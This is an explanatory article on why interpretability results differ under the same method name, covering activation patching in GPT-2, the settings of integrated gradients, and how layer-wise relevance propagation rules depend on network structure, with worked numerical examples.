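# Implementation Variance in Interpretability Evidence

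## Interpretability evidence and what it means to repeat it

Interpretability research in machine learning tries to explain why a trained model gives the outputs it does. Its evidence might be a score for each word of a prompt, or a claim that the model retrieves facts in its middle layers. Papers cite the methods by name (integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, activation patching), as if each were one fixed computation. Each name covers several related computations, and two of these can give different results for the same model.

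Activation patching is a clear example of a method that analysts can implement differently. Suppose two analysts want to know where GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 2019 language model, retrieves the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Each runs the model three times. The first run uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the model's intermediate numbers. The second uses a damaged prompt, on which the model no longer answers "Paris". The third uses the damaged prompt again but restores the saved numbers at one place in the model. If "Paris" returns, that place matters for the answer. The method doesn't specify how to damage the prompt, so one analyst adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Eiffel Tower", while the other replaces those words with "The Colosseum".

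Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, ran both versions on 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, the effect of restoring the saved numbers had a clear peak around layer 16 of 48, which fits earlier work by Meng and colleagues that placed factual recall in the early-middle layers. With the swapped name, the peak barely showed. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, however many neighbouring layers they restored at once. An analyst who used noise would therefore report a site of factual recall, while one who swapped the name would have little reason to single out layer 16, and both could truthfully write that they had used activation patching. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper peak, so Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that noise always exaggerates.

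Researchers can tolerate that kind of ambiguity for a while, but it is harder to accept in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of the most capable AI systems write safety cases too. If part of the evidence is an interpretability result, the reviewer needs to know whether a second competent team would have got the same result.

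### Networks and the methods that explain them

A neural network is a calculation in stages, called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them using coefficients called weights, and passes on a new list. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers in the lists, called activations, depend on the input, and these are what the two analysts saved and restored. A language model finishes by computing a raw score, or logit, for each word or word fragment that could come next, then converting the logits into probabilities. Many experiments report a logit difference, such as the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one number earlier in the calculation changes slightly.

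Most language models are transformers. Their layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and blocks that process each position separately. Much of the evidence on repeatability comes from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads and 124 million parameters (*Same behavior, different mechanism*, 2026). It is tiny by current standards, and analysing it takes so little compute that researchers can do it thousands of times.

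Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) both explain a single output. Integrated gradients scores each part of the input by adding up gradients as the input moves in small steps from a neutral reference, the baseline, to its real value. LRP starts from the output score, divides it among the numbers one layer back, and repeats this until it reaches the input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) contrasts work on single decisions with later research into how a model solves a whole class of problems. Activation patching is often used for the second kind of research and usually produces a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components and connections that, according to the researchers, carries out one behaviour.

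Indirect-object identification is the standard test case for finding circuits. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched GPT-2 small for this circuit under thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations. Of the 7,561 combinations that yielded a conclusion, 47.9% placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers and 43.6% mainly in the late ones.

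### Five sources of disagreement

Implementation variance is any difference between results reported under the same method name that comes from code, defaults, settings or numerical arithmetic. Its four sources are software defects, floating-point error, unstated defaults and defensible analytic choices. Sampling can also make results differ. It falls outside the definition because it can do so even when the code and settings are identical, but anyone comparing two results has to account for it.

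A software defect is code that does something other than what its author intended. Mahale found such a defect in the circuit library under study. One of the seven documented ways to search for a circuit crashed on the library's own standard task in all 220 configurations that used it. Defects that return a plausible number are worse, because a crash wastes time but doesn't mislead anyone. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) mentions an economist who tried to reproduce earlier results and found errors in a statistics program that many others in the field were using.

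Floating-point error arises because computers store each value with a limited number of digits. In a common 16-bit format, numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 come in steps of two. Adding 1 to 2,048 therefore gives 2,048, however many times it is repeated, but adding two ones together first and then adding the result gives 2,050. Processors that split a long sum among parallel units may add the pieces in a different order each time, so the last digits can differ between otherwise identical runs. The National Academies treat such results as equally credible approximations, provided someone has worked out how much variation to expect.

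An unstated default is a setting that the software fills in and the paper never mentions. Stanford researchers trained five copies of GPT-2 small with a change to the original model. Each layer divides its attention scores by an extra factor, the layer number plus one. *Same behavior, different mechanism* ran each model according to its own configuration file. A loading script that applied the ordinary GPT-2 formula to the Stanford weights could run without an error, and the analyst would then be studying a different model from the one Stanford trained.

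A defensible analytic choice is one that competent people can reasonably make differently, as with noise and swapped names, so there is no bug to fix. Mahale's grid included seven methods of removing a component from the model and four measures of how well the rest performs. The same problem arose earlier in brain imaging. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which separate research groups analysed the same dataset to answer the same question and got different results. Whether a setting counts as a choice or a default depends more on the analyst than on the setting, since one analyst may choose a baseline deliberately while another uses the same baseline because the library supplied it.

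Sampling causes some variation because an analyst can test a model on only a limited number of prompts, and another batch would give a slightly different answer. The seed, the number that fixes a computer's random draws, controls different things in different studies. In Mahale's study it determines which prompts are analyzed, and holding it fixed hardly reduced the disagreement between conclusions. The five Stanford models were trained with different seeds, so each has different weights. If two of those models turn out to have different circuits, both analyses may be right.

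The larger the sampling effect, the larger any other effect must be before it can be detected. Suppose two libraries give attribution scores that differ by 5%. If a new batch of prompts changes either library's scores by 10%, the comparison does not yet show a difference between the libraries. The same 5% gap would show one if a new batch changed the scores by only 0.1%.

### A different question, or a poor answer to the same one

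Statisticians separate the estimand, the exact quantity a study is meant to measure, from the estimator, the procedure that approximates it. Training material from the ICH, the international body that harmonises rules for drug trials, describes the two as what to estimate and how to estimate it. *What Is Your Estimand?* argues more generally that authors should state the target in precise terms that do not depend on any statistical model.

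For example, two people can measure the distance from a house to an office and get different answers without either being wrong. One draws a straight line on a map and gets 6 kilometres. The other drives there and reads 8 on the odometer. A better odometer would not remove the difference, so they have to say which distance they mean. Averaging the two gives 7 kilometres, which is neither the straight-line distance nor the driving distance. But if two cars drive the same road and their odometers read 8.0 and 8.4, at least one odometer is off. The remedy then is to calibrate the odometers, and to repeat the trip if the readings vary between trips.

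Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, find the first sort of confusion throughout interpretability research. One of their examples is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. A probe measures whether an analyst can read a concept, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from the activations. Measuring how much the output would change if someone altered that concept inside the model requires an intervention, but researchers use probe results to support claims about this effect.

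The Eiffel Tower case is harder to classify. On one reading, the two analysts have different estimands. The noise version measures how far one layer can restore an answer after most information about the subject has gone, while the swap measures how far that layer can turn "Rome" back into "Paris". Neither is an error, and the analysts should state which they mean. Zhang and Nanda lean towards another reading. They suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike any in its training and so disrupts the mechanism under study, and they offer some evidence, which they call tentative. If they are right, and the target is how the model retrieves facts in ordinary use, then noise is a poor estimator of that target and analysts should drop it. Choosing between the readings requires a stated target, which analysts do not give by writing only "we applied activation patching".

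*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory accounts of one mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that each account was partly correct and that the papers' methods had made the two incomparable. More runs of either experiment would not have revealed this.

Fixing the estimand does not settle how to interpret the result. Méloux and colleagues point out that a patching effect has exactly one correct value once the model, the inputs and the intervention are specified. However, a large effect does not establish that the mechanism is located in that component, which is the conclusion usually drawn. Networks often contain redundant pathways, each sufficient to produce the behaviour, so several incompatible accounts can fit the same measurements. Two teams can therefore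 agree exactly on the effect and still have no grounds for the claim about location.

### Reproduction and replication

Scientists have used "reproduce" and "replicate" in conflicting ways. The National Academies define reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies of the same question that each collect their own data. Until 2020, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) used the words in nearly the opposite senses. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped them, so "reproduced" now means that another team got the result with the original authors' materials, and "replicated" means that another team got it with materials it developed independently. Badges that ACM gave to papers before the change have the old meanings.

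The two bodies still differ over replication, since one stresses new data and the other new code. Interpretability needs both, because a result can depend on the prompts as easily as on the library. Here, reproduction means running the same code on the same data. It exposes different faults from replication, which means reaching the claim again with independent code, data or settings.

| Source of disagreement | Reproduction | Replication |
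|---|---|---|
| Software defect | Repeats the wrong answer, unless the program crashes or someone reads the code | Exposes it if the second team does not use the same faulty library |
| Floating-point error | Exposes it when the hardware or the order of operations changes | Exposes it, mixed with larger differences |
| Unstated default | Misses it, because the default comes with the code | Exposes it if the second team fills the gap differently |
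| Analytic choice | Misses it | Exposes it only if the second team chooses differently |
| Sampling | Misses it while the seed stays fixed | Exposes it if the second team draws new prompts |

Reproduction is the weaker test, yet it often fails. The National Academies report that when the *American Journal of Political Science* arranged for outsiders to rerun the analysis in every article it accepted, 8 of the first 116 reproduced on the first attempt. They also cite a survey of 400 algorithms presented at two leading AI conferences, in which 6% of the presenters had shared their code. These figures are old, and shared libraries have since made reruns easier in interpretability. But shared libraries also weaken replication, because two teams that import the same package also import its defects and defaults, so their agreement is weak evidence that neither affected the result.

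A failed replication shows that two results differ, but not why. If the second team changed the library, the prompts and the metric together, any of the five sources could explain the difference. Finding the cause takes further experiments that change one thing at a time.

A successful replication also fails to reveal any flaw that both teams share. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to respond. The standard analysis at the time tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so any laboratory that followed it could have found a similar false result. Méloux and colleagues ran a similar test on BERT, an older language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. They fed it 300 film reviews, and a simple probe on its activations still predicted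 better than chance whether a review was favourable. A second team could replicate that finding with its own code and reviews, but the result still would not show what the model had learned in training. To catch the mistake, an analyst has to run the same probe on the trained model and on a randomised copy and compare the scores.

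## Integrated gradients: what the formula leaves to the programmer

Integrated gradients has an exact mathematical definition, so it should be one of the easier interpretability methods to reproduce. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed the method, which gives each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a score called an attribution. The score is meant to measure how much that feature contributed to one output of a network.

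A simpler method would use only the gradient at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues show how this fails with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a common network operation that turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x would get no credit for the output, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raised it from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient over the path from 0 to 2, including the stretch where the output was still rising. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in x, which is 2, gives 1, the full change in the output.

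In general, let F be the output, x the input and x′ the baseline, which stands for the absence of information. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient for feature i along that line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If F is a probability, an attribution of 0.3 accounts for 30 percentage points of that difference.

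Sundararajan and colleagues also require implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions, however they are built. Integrated gradients meets this axiom because a gradient depends only on the function. Layer-wise relevance propagation does not meet it. "Implementation" here means how the network is built, not the program that computes the attributions. The axiom compares two networks under one fixed calculation, so it does not guarantee that two programs will give the same attributions for the same network if they use different baselines or approximate the integral with different sums.

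Even the narrower guarantee fails where the function has no gradient. One example is max(x₁, x₂), the larger of two numbers, at the input (1,1) with baseline (0,0), where the two numbers are tied all along the path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point out that this function has no gradient at a tie, so integrated gradients has no value here, though a program will still return one. A programmer could write the function as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ or as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁, which are equal for every input. If the software treats the slope of ReLU at zero as zero, as it usually does, the first version gives all the credit to x₂ and the second gives it all to x₁. Real inputs rarely stay tied along a whole path, so in practice the user's settings matter far more than how the function is written.

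### Settings that change the answer

For the function F = x₁·x₂ at the input (1,1), the attributions depend on the baseline. From (0,0), the gradient for x₁ equals x₂, which rises from 0 to 1 at a constant rate and averages 0.5. By symmetry, the same is true for x₂, so each feature gets 0.5. From (1,0), x₁ does not change and gets 0, while x₂ gets 1. From (0,1), x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. Each pair adds up to 1 and satisfies completeness, so an analyst cannot use completeness to choose among these baselines.

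The attributions also depend on the path. If the path starts from (0,0) again but raises x₁ to 1 before raising x₂, the output does not change while x₁ moves because x₂ is still zero, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. Sundararajan and colleagues note that every such path satisfies both completeness and implementation invariance. Later variants use other paths. Blur integrated gradients starts from a blurred image and sharpens it, and guided integrated gradients builds its path step by step to avoid places where the gradient is unusually large.

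A computer usually cannot evaluate the integral exactly, so it adds up gradients at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues use a right-hand sum, which takes the gradient at the end of each step. With 20 steps from (0,0), this gives each feature 0.525. The total is 1.05, which is 0.05 more than completeness requires. This difference is called the convergence delta. A midpoint sum takes the gradient halfway through each step and is exact here because the gradient changes at a constant rate.

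The user also has to decide which output to explain. Suppose a classifier has a logit of x₁ for "cat" and −x₂ for "dog". At (1,1), with baseline (0,0), the cat logit depends only on x₁, so x₁ gets an attribution of 1 and x₂ gets 0. The probability of "cat" also rises when the dog logit falls, so if the user explains the probability instead, x₁ and x₂ get equal attributions of about 0.19 each.

Finally, some software lets the user leave out the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ and report the average gradient alone. For x₁·x₂ with baseline (1,0), leaving it out changes the attributions from 0 and 1 to 0.5 and 1, which no longer add up to the change in the output. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) calls the form with the factor global attribution, which measures a feature's effect relative to the baseline. It calls the form without the factor local attribution, which measures how sensitive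 the output is to the feature.

The table compares the defaults in three sets of documentation. The first is the *Integrated Gradients* page for Captum, a library for the neural network framework PyTorch. The second is a tutorial from TensorFlow, another framework, which includes its own code. The third is the documentation for SHAP, which offers a variant called expected gradients that averages over many baselines drawn at random from a background dataset.

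| Setting | Captum | TensorFlow tutorial | SHAP, expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Zero for every feature | Black image (all zeros) | No default; the user supplies a background dataset |
| Path | Straight line | Straight line | Straight line from each sampled baseline |
| Number of points | 50 | 51, marking off 50 steps | 200 random samples |
| Integration rule | Gauss-Legendre | Trapezoidal | Average over random points |
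| Output explained | Whatever function the user passes in | Probability of the chosen class | All outputs of the model the user passes in |
| Multiplies by input minus baseline | Yes, unless the user turns it off | Yes | Yes |
| Reports convergence delta | Only on request | Not in the main code | No option for it |
| Random seed | Not needed | Not needed | Not fixed |

The trapezoidal rule averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, and Gauss-Legendre uses unevenly spaced points with unequal weights. For x₁·x₂ with a baseline of (0,0), both give exactly 0.5 for each input. Expected gradients, with (0,0) as the only background example, would average 200 random numbers between 0 and 1. Each attribution would have a standard error of about 0.02, so runs with different seeds would often differ in the second decimal place.

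Defaults differ in other packages too. PnPXAI's *IntegratedGradients* uses 20 steps. Xplique's *Integrated Gradients* explains the model's last layer by default, but Xplique recommends using the layer before the softmax, the operation that turns logits into probabilities. If a classifier ends in a softmax, users have to override the default to follow this advice.

The formula printed in a paper or tutorial does not always match the code either. The TensorFlow tutorial prints a right-hand sum but its code uses the trapezoidal rule, so a reader who coded the printed formula with 50 steps would get 0.51 in the toy example instead of 0.50. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) prints a sum of N + 1 gradients and weights each by 1/N. With N = 20, the result would be 5% too large even for a constant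 gradient. Its experiments used Captum, so the error probably did not affect the results, but it would affect a replication coded from the printed formula.

Some papers leave out settings that a second team would need to repeat the work. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) identifies its baseline only as the default of Captum's tool for language models. For a related method, the study replaced every token (a word or word fragment) with token 0, which in GPT-2's vocabulary is an exclamation mark, not a vector of zeros. The study also used integrated gradients to explain a logit, but used erasure, which removes words and measures the effect, to explain a probability. Any difference between the two methods' results could therefore come partly from explaining different outputs.

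### How many steps are enough

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral. They used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because its output changed less smoothly. The TensorFlow tutorial says accurate results can take thousands. More steps take longer to compute. In a speed test by Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2,990 steps on a single image took 41.6 seconds on one graphics processor.

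*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate upper limit on the error of a left-hand sum, which takes the gradient at the start of each step. The limit is half the sum, over all steps, of the gradient's rate of change times the square of the step's length. For x₁·x₂ with 20 equal steps, it is 0.025 per feature, which matches the actual error, since the left-hand sum gives 0.475 instead of 0.5. Doubling the number of steps halves the limit. Putting more points where the gradient changes fastest, as the paper's method does, also lowers it. In the TensorFlow tutorial's example, a photograph of a fireboat, the gradient mostly flattens out over the last 40% of the path, so equal spacing puts many points where it changes little.

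Computing the sum for a language model can take many gradient evaluations. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), which applied integrated gradients to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, notes that large language models often need many steps before the sum converges, and that the computation required may limit how far the method scales. *XU-RS* (2026), which computes attributions for a language model's uncertainty, used 128 reference inputs, with 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. This took 73,216 gradient evaluations, compared with 262,144 if every reference had used 2,048 points. Nobody ran the larger calculation, so it is not known how much accuracy was lost by using fewer points.

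By comparison, *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) used 8 steps on models that take text and images as input. The paper notes that exact integrated gradients satisfies completeness, but a sum of 8 gradients may not come close to satisfying it. Eight steps may have been enough for these models, and another team could check because the paper states its baseline, output and step count.

Image networks can need far fewer steps. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applied a related method, which attributes a network's output to routes through it, to 1,012 validation images of one class. With a black baseline, the completeness error was below 1% of the output difference even at 8 steps. The study also compared individual contributions at 64 steps with their values at 512 steps. The errors were at least a hundred times smaller than a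 typical contribution, and the top-ranked routes overlapped by more than 0.9 on the vast majority of images.

That second check is necessary because a small convergence delta does not show that each attribution is right. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the delta of a Riemann sum equals its error in integrating the total change along the path. But errors in separate features can cancel. For F = x₁ + x₁² − x₂² at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), the correct attributions are 2 and −1. A 20-step right-hand sum gives 2.05 and −1.05, which are both wrong but still add up to exactly 1, so the delta is zero. A more direct test is to double the number of steps and see whether the individual attributions change.

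The number of steps can also affect a comparison between methods. *Strengthening Interpretability* (Singhi and Kumari, 2024) tried to reproduce results for IDGI, an add-on meant to remove noise from integrated gradients. It tested ten image classifiers on 33,000 to 39,000 correctly classified images each, using 8 to 128 steps. The results mostly matched the original claims, but IDGI was more sensitive to the number of steps than plain integrated gradients. IDGI assumes that the network's output changes linearly between neighbouring points, which is less accurate when the points are far apart. Two teams could therefore disagree about how much IDGI helps because they used different step counts. Singhi and Kumari also found stark differences between the maps that guided integrated gradients produced on a GPU and on a CPU. That method uses the gradients to choose its path, so small rounding differences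 could change the path, though this explanation is a guess.

### Experiments with baselines

More steps reduce numerical error, but the programmer still has to choose a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one for which the model's output is close to zero, such as a black image, but warn that a near-zero output is not sufficient. For example, someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. The altered picture would meet the criterion but still be full of information, traces of which could appear in the attributions.

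When the baseline is a black image, black pixels always get an attribution of zero because they do not differ from the baseline, even when they make up the object in the picture. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, examined this problem with Inception V4, an image classifier, using 500 steps. Their alternatives were a blurred copy of the image, two kinds of random noise, the image that differs most from the input, and real images from the training data. To compare baselines, they took 1,000 correctly classified images, removed the pixels with the highest attributions and measured how far the logit for the right class fell. A larger fall suggests that the network relied on those pixels.

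Training images and uniform random noise did better as baselines than most of the alternatives, but the blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. When the test removed a box around the centre of the high-scoring region, all the baselines performed alike and only slightly better than random attributions. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline. Their test has to replace the removed pixels with something, so it depends, like the baseline, on a choice about how to represent a missing pixel. A test that blurs pixels to remove them may favour attributions computed from a blurred baseline.

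Choosing a baseline is harder for text than for images, because text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a vector of zeros for each word. They acknowledged that this is not valid text, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so zero is the natural limit. Aghababaei and colleagues compared zeros, a mask token, a padding token and the average of all the word vectors as baselines for a classifier that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. They tested tweets, film reviews and personal stories, using between 20 and 1,000 steps. They judged each setting by how much the output changed when they removed the top-scoring words, and by how well those words alone preserved it. This treats the baseline as a parameter to tune, and which baseline scores best may depend on how the test removes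 words.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to prefer the mask token as the baseline for some models. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in hidden words, so it often sees the mask token during training as a sign that information is missing. Ordinary language models, which predict the next word, have no such token, and the paper argues that they never learned to read zero vectors or padding as missing information. This is a good argument for starting from the mask. The paper also claims that the model was trained on the states along the path, which is harder to accept because ordinary masked training shows a model either the mask or a real word, never a vector 40% of the way between them.

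### Whether the axioms single out one method

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that path methods, which add up gradients along a path from baseline to input, are the only attribution methods that meet four axioms. These are completeness, implementation invariance, linearity, and a rule that a feature with no effect on the output gets zero attribution. Linearity requires that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks be the same weighted sum of the two networks' attributions. They then argued that integrated gradients, which uses the straight-line path, is the only path method that always treats interchangeable features equally.

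Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that another method, Shapley-Shubik, also meets the axioms. It switches features from baseline to input value one at a time and averages the results over every possible order. The two methods can disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), at the input (1,3) with baseline (0,0), integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path, while Shapley-Shubik attributes half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

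Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, worked out when this kind of averaging agrees with integrated gradients. The two match on x₁·x₂. On x₁·x₂² at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), their formulas give 1/3 for x₁ and 2/3 for x₂ under integrated gradients, but 1/2 for each under averaging. They also fitted small networks to 10,000 simulated data points and compared the methods at 100 points. They judged the differences "not excessively big" and suggested choosing by convenience. The networks had at most eight input variables, so these results are limited evidence about language models.

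Other researchers later found counterexamples to both parts of the original uniqueness argument. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired it with different axioms. One added axiom requires that no feature get a negative attribution if the output never falls on the way from baseline to input. Together with completeness, linearity and the zero rule, this axiom still permits many methods, namely any average of path methods in which each feature moves in only one direction. They need further conditions to single out integrated gradients. For example, among methods that use one such path, only integrated gradients treats interchangeable features equally and is unaffected by changes of unit, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

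An analyst who accepts those conditions has a principled reason to use the straight line. But these theorems all assume a given baseline, so they give no reason to prefer (0,0) over (1,0) in the toy example. They also don't determine the number of steps or the choice between logit and probability.

### Is baseline dependence a defect?

Sturmfels and colleagues describe a medical model that predicts a patient's risk from measurements including blood sugar. For a patient with a blood sugar of zero, which would be fatal, the model correctly predicts high risk. If an analyst uses zero as the baseline, the patient's blood sugar does not differ from it, so the method attributes none of the risk to blood sugar, which looks like a plain failure.

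It is also correct for the baseline used. Compared with another patient whose blood sugar is zero, this patient's blood sugar explains none of the difference in risk. The analyst presumably wanted a comparison with a healthy or typical patient, so the mistake was in the choice of baseline. On this view, each baseline defines a different estimand, and the three answers for x₁·x₂ are all correct. For example, if x₁ is already 1, raising x₂ does account for the whole change.

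Expected gradients fits this view as well. Its attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the background data, so it compares an input with a typical one, provided the data represent what the analyst means by typical. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) similarly uses a baseline that masks the prompt and leaves the text generated so far unchanged, so the attributions add up to the effect of inserting the prompt. The paper calls this decomposition exact, which is true of the total if the integral is accurate, but each word's share still depends on the choice of a straight-line path.

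The argument is weaker for the four text baselines that Aghababaei and colleagues compared. Few people want to know how a sentence differs from a row of padding tokens or a row of zeros. All four baselines are meant to represent a sentence with its information removed, and some may do so badly. If two of them give different attributions, at least one is a poor estimate of what the analyst wanted. Nobody has an independent measure of missing information to check them against, and tests that remove words also require someone to choose a replacement.

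## Layer-wise relevance propagation: how the result depends on the way a network is written

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The analyst must choose a propagation rule, the formula that passes scores from one layer back to the one before, but does not need a baseline. Some propagation rules give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

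### Sharing a score backwards

Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a logit of 2. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats this amount as relevance and divides it among the neurons in the layer below. Each of these neurons contributed its activation times its connection weight to the logit, and it receives relevance in proportion to that contribution. LRP then divides each neuron's relevance among that neuron's inputs in the same way, down to the pixels or words. If a neuron feeds several others, LRP adds up the shares it receives from them. The total relevance therefore stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compares this to an electrical circuit, where the current entering a junction equals the current leaving it.

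Let xᵢ be the activation of neuron i, wᵢⱼ the weight from i to neuron j in the next layer, and zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ the contribution of i to j. The sum of the contributions to j, plus any constant (bias) that the neuron adds, is zⱼ. The basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

This rule is unstable when zⱼ is close to zero. If contributions of 100 and −99.9 leave a total of 0.1, a relevance of 1 splits into 1,000 and −999. The epsilon rule enlarges the denominator slightly, which keeps the shares bounded but loses some relevance:

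Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

The alpha-beta rule shares out positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α·zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ + β·zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, zⱼ⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions, and zᵢⱼ⁻ and zⱼ⁻ are the same quantities for negative contributions. Bach and colleagues require α + β = 1. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* puts a minus sign in front of β and requires α − β = 1. A common setting, LRP-α2β1, therefore means β = −1 in the formula above and β = 1 in the other version. Using α = 2 and β = 1 in the formula above would triple the relevance at every neuron that has both positive and negative contributions.

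The gamma rule multiplies each positive weight by 1 + γ before computing the shares. At γ = 0 it is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which ignores negative contributions. The table shows how each rule divides a relevance of 2 for a neuron with contributions of 3 and −1 and no bias.

| Rule | Share of the +3 input | Share of the −1 input | Total |
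|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.5 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |

Four of the five rules conserve the total, so conservation is not enough to choose between them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about whole methods, since LRP and integrated gradients both preserve a total but distribute it differently. The rule in the last row is also undefined when a neuron has no negative contributions, because its β term is then 0/0. A program that counts this term as zero will pass down twice the relevance it should.

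LRP also has an implicit baseline. Under all of these rules, an input of zero contributes nothing and so gets no relevance, just as it would under integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

### One function, two networks

Two small networks illustrate how LRP can break the axiom of implementation invariance. Network A computes x₁ + x₂ directly. Network B has two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁), and outputs h₁ − h₂. When x₁ and x₂ are not negative, ReLU has no effect, so B also computes x₁ + x₂.

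At (1,1) both networks output 2. In A each input contributes 1, so the basic rule and the α = 1, β = 0 rule both give (1,1). In B, h₁ contributes 3 to the output and h₂ contributes −1, as in the table. The basic rule gives h₁ a relevance of 3, of which 2 goes to x₁ and 1 to x₂. It gives h₂ a relevance of −1, all of which goes to x₁. The result is (1,1), the same as for A. The α = 1, β = 0 rule leaves out the subtraction of h₂, which cancels half of x₁'s contribution through h₁. It gives all the relevance to h₁ and splits it two to one between x₁ and x₂, so the result is (4/3, 2/3).

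The epsilon rule also violates the axiom, though the discrepancy shrinks as ε decreases. At ε = 0.5, the rule gives (0.8, 0.8) for A and about (0.84, 0.69) for B.

The basic rule passes this test only if zⱼ includes the bias. In a ReLU network, it is then the same as multiplying each input by its gradient, which depends only on the function. Sundararajan and colleagues give a counterexample with two networks that give the same output for every input, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). At (3,1) both output 1. If zⱼ includes the −1, the basic rule gives (3, −1) for both networks, which adds up to 2 because the remaining −1 is assigned to the bias. If the program leaves the bias out of zⱼ, as some packages do, the attributions add up to 1 but are (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second.

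### Batch normalisation and canonisation

Network B is contrived, but many image classifiers have a similar redundancy. Batch normalisation, which makes training more stable, subtracts a mean from each activation, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. After training, all four numbers are fixed, so the step is a multiplication and a shift, and a programmer can merge it into the neighbouring layer without changing any output.

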